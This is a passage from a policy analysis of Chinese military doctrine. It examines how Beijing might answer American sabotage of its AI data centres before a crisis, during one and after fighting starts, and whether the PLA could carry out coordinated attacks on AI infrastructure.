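Active defence has been the basis of Chinese strategy since Mao Zedong's writings in the 1930s. In its 2015 white paper on military strategy, the government promised that China would not attack unless attacked, but would surely counterattack if attacked. The paper also combines strategic defence with offence in campaigns and battles. China presents itself as the defender in the war as a whole, but its forces may attack first in a particular battle.

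It is less obvious what China counts as being attacked. The 2001 textbook *Science of Military Strategy* distinguishes between a "first shot" in politics and one in tactics. In its account, another country or organisation that violates China's sovereignty or territorial integrity has fired the political first shot, even if nobody has fired a weapon, and China then has the right to fire the first tactical shot. The textbook adds that striking second in the strategic sense doesn't mean waiting passively for the enemy's attack.

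China's government has interpreted the principle flexibly before, describing its large offensives against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as counterattacks in self-defence.

Sabotage of a data centre could easily count as a political first shot. Beijing claims sovereignty over computer networks on its territory, and the passage in the 2001 textbook sets no minimum amount of damage. If American hackers caused a fire at a cluster in Inner Mongolia, China would therefore have a doctrinal basis for using force. A smaller intrusion might also provide one if Beijing chose to describe it as a first shot.

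Active defence permits China to strike but does not oblige it to. China's leaders could also call the fire a crime or an accident and avoid the question of whether to retaliate. The principle is therefore a poor guide to whether Beijing would retaliate, though it is more useful for predicting how Beijing would justify doing so. Washington should worry most about sabotage when Beijing is already considering war over Taiwan, because the sabotage could give party leaders the evidence of foreign aggression they would want for audiences at home and abroad.

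The textbook long predates large AI clusters, but the distinction between the two kinds of first shot still matters because active defence remains official policy and no known later public text draws a clearer line for cyberattacks on commercial computing.

### War control

War control is the PLA's thinking on how to keep a war within limits. Its aims in the 2001 textbook include preventing an unwanted war and, if war comes, winning with few losses. A planner applying it to sabotage would look for a response that stops further attacks without starting a larger war than China wants.

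Burgess Laird's *War Control* (CNAS, 2017), the best-known Western account of Chinese thinking on escalation, finds that Chinese writers have considerable faith in leaders' ability to manage it. These writers also want to seize the initiative early, partly by attacking information systems, which Laird thinks could provoke the escalation they hope to control. Attacks that Beijing considers measured, such as blinding a few satellites to discourage intervention, could look to Washington like the start of a general attack.

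American supporters of sabotage expect its early steps to be a controlled signal. Laird's account suggests that PLA planners are similarly confident in their own signals, so each side might escalate while believing it was showing restraint.

Fiona Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) helps to explain which weapons China would use if it decided to punish an attack. Cunningham argues that China invested in cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional precision missiles because it wanted to pressure the United States without relying on threats to use nuclear weapons first or on forces that could win a conventional war outright. These weapons give Beijing options between a diplomatic protest and a nuclear threat, and cyberattacks are the least visible of them. The book is about coercion in general, so it does not predict that China would use any of these weapons over a damaged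 AI project.

### The possible answers

China's easiest answer to covert sabotage would be to repair the damage and say nothing, since admitting an attack would reveal that its defences had failed and create public pressure to respond. If the sabotage only spoiled a training run, engineers could restart from an earlier saved copy. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and carried on. But silence becomes harder to justify with every attack, especially if the attacks destroy chips that China can't easily replace. Silence could also confirm the belief that Hu most wants to dispel, that China will not hit back.

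Exposing the sabotage would have few drawbacks and would keep Beijing's other options open. China did this in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security publicly accused the United States of an intrusion at the National Time Service Center that it said began in 2022. Chinese officials have since used the case to answer American accusations and to call for talks. Exposure could also put on record that the United States fired the political first shot, in case Beijing later wanted to use force. But investigators might have to reveal how they detected the intruder, and Beijing might prefer not to advertise that one of its most important AI companies was vulnerable.

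Beijing could retaliate in kind by sabotaging an American AI data centre. Washington would understand the connection, and Chinese hackers may already have some of the access they need. But an equal exchange would favour the United States, which can replace chips more easily. Most of the largest American data centres are also in the United States, where, according to the Modern War Institute article, they are protected from all but the most aggressive attacks. Hu suggests American data centres in the Asia-Pacific as an early target. These are easier to reach, but attacking them would involve the host countries, and a targeted data centre might be running a Chinese customer's work.

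There is little evidence of how China would conduct such an exchange. In an exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing against members of two congressional committees. The exercise can test American officials, but it can't show how Beijing would answer sabotage of its AI, because the agent had no publicly known case to learn from.

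Striking other infrastructure would let China choose targets that matter more to its own plans. If the United States damaged a Chinese training cluster during a crisis, Chinese hackers might disrupt the railways and ports that American forces need to reach the Pacific. That would suit system destruction warfare much better than an attack on an American training cluster. But it would affect civilians far from the original dispute and use up access to those networks that the PLA might need on the first day of a war. Washington might also treat it as a major escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response.

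Once a war had begun, China could answer the sabotage as part of its existing campaign. The PLA would already be attacking American command posts, communications and logistics, so it would not need a separate operation. At most, planners might move an American computing site higher on their target list. This would save scarce missiles and network access for targets that affected the battle. But American officials could not tell which attack was the reply, so it would do little to deter more sabotage.

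Threatening wider escalation could discourage further sabotage without China having to attack anything. Hu recommends this approach in peacetime, including faster production of nuclear warheads. The threat is more believable in response to a missile strike on a Chinese data centre than to a ruined training run, because few people would expect China to risk nuclear war over a delayed AI model. A threat that Beijing did not carry out would also weaken later ones. China's no-first-use nuclear policy and the principle of war control are further restraints.

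China could also respond by non-military means, for example by restricting exports that American companies need. Hu's second column recommends answering American sanctions in kind and using China's "trump cards", which it doesn't specify. Economic pressure would suit a response to peacetime sabotage because Beijing could increase or withdraw it in stages, but it would work too slowly to affect a battle.

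### The same attack at three moments

Suppose that American hackers take over the cooling controls of a commercial cluster in Inner Mongolia that is training one of China's best AI models. The chips overheat, and a fire destroys 20,000 of them, about ten days of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Nobody dies. The cluster does no known work for the PLA, and Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States within a day. (The scenario is invented, and the answers are inferences from the reasoning above.)

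Before a crisis, Beijing would probably repair the cluster, search other data centres for the same intruders and keep the cause quiet for a while. With no American forces moving, the sabotage would look like an attack on Chinese technology rather than the start of a war. Officials might expose it months later, when it suited them. Chinese hackers might also covertly damage an American AI company's systems, although that would risk an exchange that favours the United States. Stokes's suggestion that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation is most plausible before a crisis.

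Now suppose the fire happens during a crisis. The PLA is holding large exercises around Taiwan, American aircraft carriers are sailing towards the region, and China's leaders have not decided whether to fight. Beijing would probably first protect itself by putting forces on higher alert, moving commanders to backup posts and disconnecting important networks from the internet. American intelligence would see much of this and might take it as preparation for an invasion.

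The leaders' decision would then depend heavily on what they already wanted. If they hoped to avoid war, they could expose the sabotage, demand an explanation and use the two quiet days to see whether anything followed. If they were leaning towards war, the fire would give them a justification and a reason to hurry, since the PLA would fear losing more of its networks before it could use them. A limited cyberattack on American transport would be a middle option. It would slow the arriving forces and show that Beijing would retaliate for sabotage, but it would make the next American response harder to predict.

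Beijing would learn much less from the fire if it happened on the tenth day of a war, because it would already know that it was fighting the United States. Losing a training cluster would hardly affect the landing or the blockade. Engineers would save what they could, propagandists would publicise the damage, and the PLA would continue with the targets it had already chosen. But if the cluster had been running models for a theatre headquarters, restoring that service would be urgent, and the PLA might look for an American equivalent to disable.

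| When the sabotage happens | Beijing's likely reading | Most likely answer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a crisis | An attack on China's technology | Repair, then perhaps exposure or covert retaliation | Deaths, repeated attacks or a public American admission |
| During a crisis | Possibly the opening of a war | Higher alert, exposure and demands for an explanation | Leaders who already favour war, or a second attack on military networks |
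| After fighting starts | One more attack in an existing war | Repair, with any reply folded into the campaign | Military work at the site, or signs of a long war |

The first two rows would change most if the attack used a missile instead of hackers. A missile strike would be an open attack on the Chinese mainland that could not be passed off as an accident, and Beijing would find it very hard to respond with only repairs and a press conference.

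Washington may not be entirely free to choose the timing. If it feared an imminent Chinese AI breakthrough, it might want to act at once, even in the middle of a Taiwan crisis. Waiting for calm would make the sabotage easier for Beijing to interpret correctly, but by then the AI model might be finished and copied to other sites.

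## Whether the PLA could carry out the doctrine

System destruction warfare requires accurate knowledge of the enemy's network, joint command of several services, fast damage assessment, and officers who can adapt when a plan fails. An attempt to silence an American headquarters on Okinawa just before a landing on Taiwan would test all of these. Planners would need to know which relay the headquarters would switch to if its main one failed. Hackers, jammers and a missile brigade, which belong to different forces, would have to act within the same hour. The PLA would then have to find out whether the headquarters had gone silent, and if it hadn't, a commander in the region would have to change the plan.

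China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from the PLA's self-criticism, its exercises, and the impressions of foreigners who have dealt with its forces.

### The PLA's criticism of itself

*Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the Pentagon, is the fullest account of how the PLA rates itself. It draws on Xi's speeches, PLA textbooks and the military press, and its research ended in December 2021. The study found that the PLA considers itself weaker than the United States, largely because it has made only limited progress in fighting as a networked whole.

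One gap is the PLA's knowledge of its enemy. The PLA trains against units that imitate American forces, but several PLA writers complained that these units did not resemble the real enemy closely enough. Copying an enemy's tactics takes less intelligence gathering than mapping its networks, so the PLA may also struggle to map them. Chinese analysts have misjudged a foreign army before. In 1990 they considered Iraq's army battle-tested and competent, as many Americans did, but a coalition then defeated it in about six weeks.

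Joint command has been slow to develop. Xi's reforms of 2016 created the theatre commands, but many officers still had little experience of joint staffs and a poor understanding of what other services could do. In 2015 Wang Yongnan, a leading PLA authority on systems warfare, judged the PLA less able to wage it than the United States, and listed reconnaissance, long-range precision strikes and real-time command among the areas where it lagged. The PLA has gained many missiles and satellites since then, so Wang's comparison is probably more out of date on equipment than on command.

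Another PLA textbook from 2015 acknowledged problems with both targeting and damage assessment. Poor assessment wastes missiles. Suppose the PLA wants to destroy ten relays, and each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the PLA can see the results, it fires ten missiles, finds about three relays still working and fires three more, leaving about one relay in service after 13 missiles. If it can't see the results, it has to fire two missiles at every relay, or 20 in total, to do the same damage. Cozad and colleagues worry about a similar effect, in which cautious commanders use too many weapons early and run short later.

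The PLA complains most often about its officers. After 2006, PLA Daily discussed five slogans about the force's failings more than 550 times, and nearly two-thirds of this discussion was about those on leadership and political reliability, including the "five incapables". In an Eastern Theatre Command air force exercise reported in 2020, officers under simulated attack infuriated the base commander by staying in the control tower and not knowing how to disperse or hide their aircraft in time.

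Cozad and colleagues also see a contradiction in what Xi wants. Attacks on a changing network require local commanders to make their own decisions, but Xi has been tightening the party's control over them. Officers who fear punishment for a mistake may refer decisions to their superiors, which could overload the command system when it needs to work fastest. AI could ease this problem or make it worse. A PLA textbook on theatre command warned against trusting technology too much and then using it to centralise control.

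The researchers did not check whether the PLA's complaints were accurate, and they note that many armed forces criticize themselves harshly. Editorials meant to shame officers into training harder may be exaggerated. But the same complaints recurred for more than a decade, through several reforms meant to address them, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain them all.

### What outsiders have seen

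Foreigners who have dealt with the PLA describe some of the same weaknesses. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on written sources and interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. The title is a Chinese term for what decades without combat do to an army.

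The report predicts that the PLA would struggle with joint operations in a major war and with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the plan. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers told the researchers that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones. The report also predicts trouble from corruption, which can produce defective weapons and falsified training records, and describes a culture in which a single mistake can end a career.

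Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies concentrated on strengths. They also found that China had improved in almost every area, and wrote that any military, including the American one, would struggle in a war against a major power. Their interviewees mostly knew the PLA from encounters at sea, in the air and on land. They can judge how well Chinese crews fly or handle a ship but would rarely see a cyber unit at work, so the report is better evidence about missile and air attacks than about hacking.

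Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States turn the PLA's method against it by attacking Chinese military networks in wartime to create confusion and mistrust, particularly between commanders and political commissars, the party officers who share command with them. A force that is slow to adapt would have more trouble both attacking an enemy's network and defending its own.

### The case that the PLA is built to fight

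Some analysts doubt that the PLA is even preparing seriously for war. Timothy Heath argues in RAND (2025) that its main purpose is still to keep the Communist Party in power. He warns that large stocks of advanced weapons can create an illusion of military power, and recalls that many experts expected Russia to overrun Ukraine.

Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, replies that the PLA spends money on things that would be of little use against protesters. It has built copies of Taiwanese government buildings and road junctions to train in, and a practice site where amphibious vehicles can swim ashore and fight through a village. It has also more than doubled the number of hardened aircraft shelters at its airfields. The People's Armed Police, a separate force, now handles most internal unrest. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, points to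 similar preparations, including equipment for landing forces without a port and civilian ferries that can launch armoured vehicles.

The evidence from Tirk, a researcher at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, makes it hard to believe that the PLA is only for show, but it is weaker on whether the PLA is ready. Tirk does not think the PLA has reached its 2027 goal of being able to take Taiwan despite American intervention, and doubts that Xi expects it to do so on time. Tirk and CSIS therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both expect a capable and improving force that would struggle with its most complicated operations.

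Jones and colleagues disagree with Tirk about political commissars. Jones and colleagues think a commander and a commissar could disagree or slow each other down in combat. Tirk points out that the PLA divides responsibilities between them and sees the second leader as a backup if the first is killed. Company commanders and political officers often swap roles in army exercises, and political officers on submarines have to earn the same military qualifications as their colleagues. A second leader would be valuable after a strike on a command post, but could delay a decision when a target is about to move and the two officers disagree.

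Tirk also gives some evidence that the PLA can build the networks it needs. During a 2024 exercise in Tanzania, the new Information Support Force connected command posts there to a theatre headquarters in China. The exercise involved only about a battalion, and nobody was jamming the links.

### Simulated enemies and the December 2025 exercise

The PLA's training has become more demanding since Xi took office. The US Army's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) describes units in every service that play the enemy in exercises, although the navy's is recent. The one at Zhurihe is organized like an American brigade. The Rocket Force expanded its own from a battalion to a regiment in 2018 and has another unit that creates electronic interference. Air force pilots are moving from scripted scenarios to unscripted mock combat.

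These changes address only some of the criticism in the RAND study. CSIS still found scripted exercises and falsified training in 2026, and a unit can copy an American brigade's structure without knowing how that brigade's officers would react to losing their network.

Cyber training may suffer less from this problem. China has built several national and provincial "cyber ranges", which are practice networks, and the US Army paper thinks its cyber forces probably use them to rehearse attacks on electricity grids. Civilian power companies use commercial equipment that China can often buy and study, so a range could imitate a grid fairly closely. It would be much harder to imitate a classified American system. (This comparison is an inference.)

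In December 2025 the PLA held a large joint exercise near Taiwan called Justice Mission. Its forces practised air and sea patrols, blockading important ports, gaining superiority in several domains at once, and deterring forces from beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The exercise shows that the PLA can assemble forces from several services for a task that resembles part of a real campaign. The PLA also uses such operations to learn from the Taiwanese forces it meets, a practice it calls using the enemy to train the troops. But the Taiwanese forces it met were not shooting back, hiding their headquarters or rerouting their communications under attack. The exercise is therefore better evidence of whether the PLA could begin a blockade than of whether it could paralyse a defender who adapts.

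### The removal of senior commanders

The investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli began within weeks of that exercise. On 28 August 2026 China removed both generals from the state version of the Central Military Commission, leaving two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled them in September. Xi's only remaining colleague on the commission is General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline and joined the party's Politburo in October (Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*).

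Xi has filled more of the vacancies below the commission. Newly promoted generals run several important commands, but many other senior posts appear to be held by acting or unconfirmed officers, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA in *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, does not expect Xi to fill the commission itself until the party congress in late 2027.

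The purges probably harm large joint operations most. Tirk expects them to stop the commission from doing some of its strategic work and to hinder theatre commands, but to make little difference to ordinary units. In The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), the analyst Ruby Osman similarly thinks the PLA has protected routine operations but would have trouble with a full-scale war over Taiwan. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official quoted in the same article, says removing corrupt officers makes the armed forces stronger.

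Tian could be right in the long run if competent officers replace the corrupt ones. Jones and colleagues are unsure this is happening, because Xi may be choosing loyalty over skill. PLA Daily justified the purge by saying that Zhang and Liu had done enormous damage to combat effectiveness. If that is true, the PLA was weaker than it looked while they were in charge.

### Does paralysis work?

Even a very capable PLA could fail if its enemy kept functioning under attack. The American and Israeli attack of February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, but Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres before sunrise the next day. In April the consultancy Wikistrat surveyed ten China specialists for *China's Iran Playbook* (2026), and they noted that Iran's government had survived severe attacks on its leadership.

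Ukraine is a longer test of the theory behind urban collapse warfare, and it gives the theory little support. Russia began large missile and drone attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in October 2022. Millions of people lost electricity for hours or days, but the government and the army carried on. Engineers repaired substations, power companies rationed supply, and hospitals and military units used generators.

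Chinese authors tend to explain such cases by the strength of the country under attack. PLA studies of earlier American wars blamed the defeated side's political unreliability, weak mobilisation, poor training and bad leadership, as Cozad and colleagues report. Kosovo and Iraq also taught the PLA that a government at war has to maintain civilian morale and order. Writing about Iran, PLA researchers credited cheap attacks that wore down American networks, and a Chinese scholar credited decentralised command. According to the specialists in Wikistrat's survey, Chinese planners conclude that a large, ideologically committed state can survive sustained American strikes. The same reasoning would explain Ukraine's endurance by its unity, its repair crews and its foreign help. (That last step is an inference, not a quotation from a Chinese study.)

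These explanations are plausible, but they make the doctrine hard to disprove, because its supporters can credit any collapse to hitting the right nodes and attribute any survival to unusual resilience. They also give Chinese planners a reason for caution over Taiwan. Planners would have to know in advance whether Taiwan resembles Yugoslavia in 1999 or Ukraine in 2022, which they cannot learn from satellite photographs.

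Iran and Ukraine are better tests of paralysing a country than of disrupting a force for a few hours. Iran's missile crews needed little coordination, but an American force coming to Taiwan's aid would need a great deal, because its aircraft, tankers, ships and satellites have to work together over thousands of kilometres. A short network failure at the right moment could do that force real harm even if the United States as a whole kept functioning. Taiwanese crews with mobile missiles close to the landing beaches would depend less on coordination. The doctrine may therefore work better against the forces coming to help Taiwan than against those already defending it.

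### Which attacks on AI infrastructure the PLA could manage

The PLA's weaknesses would affect some attacks on AI facilities much more than others. For each kind of attack, the table shows who would have to carry it out and what would most likely go wrong. The entries are inferred from the evidence above and do not describe a Chinese plan.

| Attack | Who has to act | What is most likely to go wrong |
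|---|---|---|
| Hacking a US data centre that runs military software | A small cyber unit, with approval from Beijing | The unit disables the wrong system, or the work moves elsewhere |
| Hacking a power company that supplies a data centre | A small cyber unit, with approval from Beijing | Generators keep the data centre running |
| Firing missiles at a data centre in Japan | A missile brigade, with approval from Beijing | The building has no military role, or nobody can tell whether the strike mattered |
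| Jamming a headquarters' links to distant AI models | Jamming units under a theatre command | The headquarters uses another link or its own servers |
| Striking the servers in a mobile headquarters | Reconnaissance and missile units under a theatre command | The headquarters moves before the missiles arrive |
| Attacking data, algorithms and computing power together during a landing | Several forces under a theatre command | The attacks do not coincide, or commanders fail to adapt |

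Hacking is the easiest attack for a small unit to attempt alone, because it needs no ships or aircraft. Tirk cites Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers named by Microsoft, as evidence that China has already begun preparing in American networks. An intruder who keeps access to a data centre can see whether its computers have stopped, which partly makes up for the PLA's weakness in damage assessment, but might not know whether a headquarters has switched to an alternative.

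A unit that can carry out an attack alone may still need permission to launch it. Tirk writes that theatre commands can direct electronic and network attacks if the effects stay within their theatre. A data centre in Virginia lies outside the Eastern Theatre Command's region, so an attack on it would presumably need approval from the Central Military Commission. Its two members could approve the attack quickly, but they would have little senior military advice about what it might provoke.

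Missile strikes on data centres would also avoid some of the PLA's problems, since the buildings do not move. Corruption could still cause some missiles to fail, but the PLA could fire more. Hitting the servers in a mobile headquarters would require dynamic targeting, which CSIS expects the PLA to struggle with. This is a problem for the doctrine because the servers that matter most in a short war are among the AI facilities that the PLA is least prepared to hit with missiles. The large commercial data centres that are easier to hit usually matter less.

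A combined attack would depend on every unit involved doing its job on time. Suppose, for illustration, that five units must act within the same hour, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. All five would succeed 59 per cent of the time. If inexperience and hesitation lowered each unit's chance to 75 per cent, the figure would fall to 24 per cent, while a cyber unit working alone would still have a 75 per cent chance. The PLA is therefore more likely to manage an isolated attack that takes an AI service offline for a time than the coordinated attack that would give it the best chance of paralysing an enemy.
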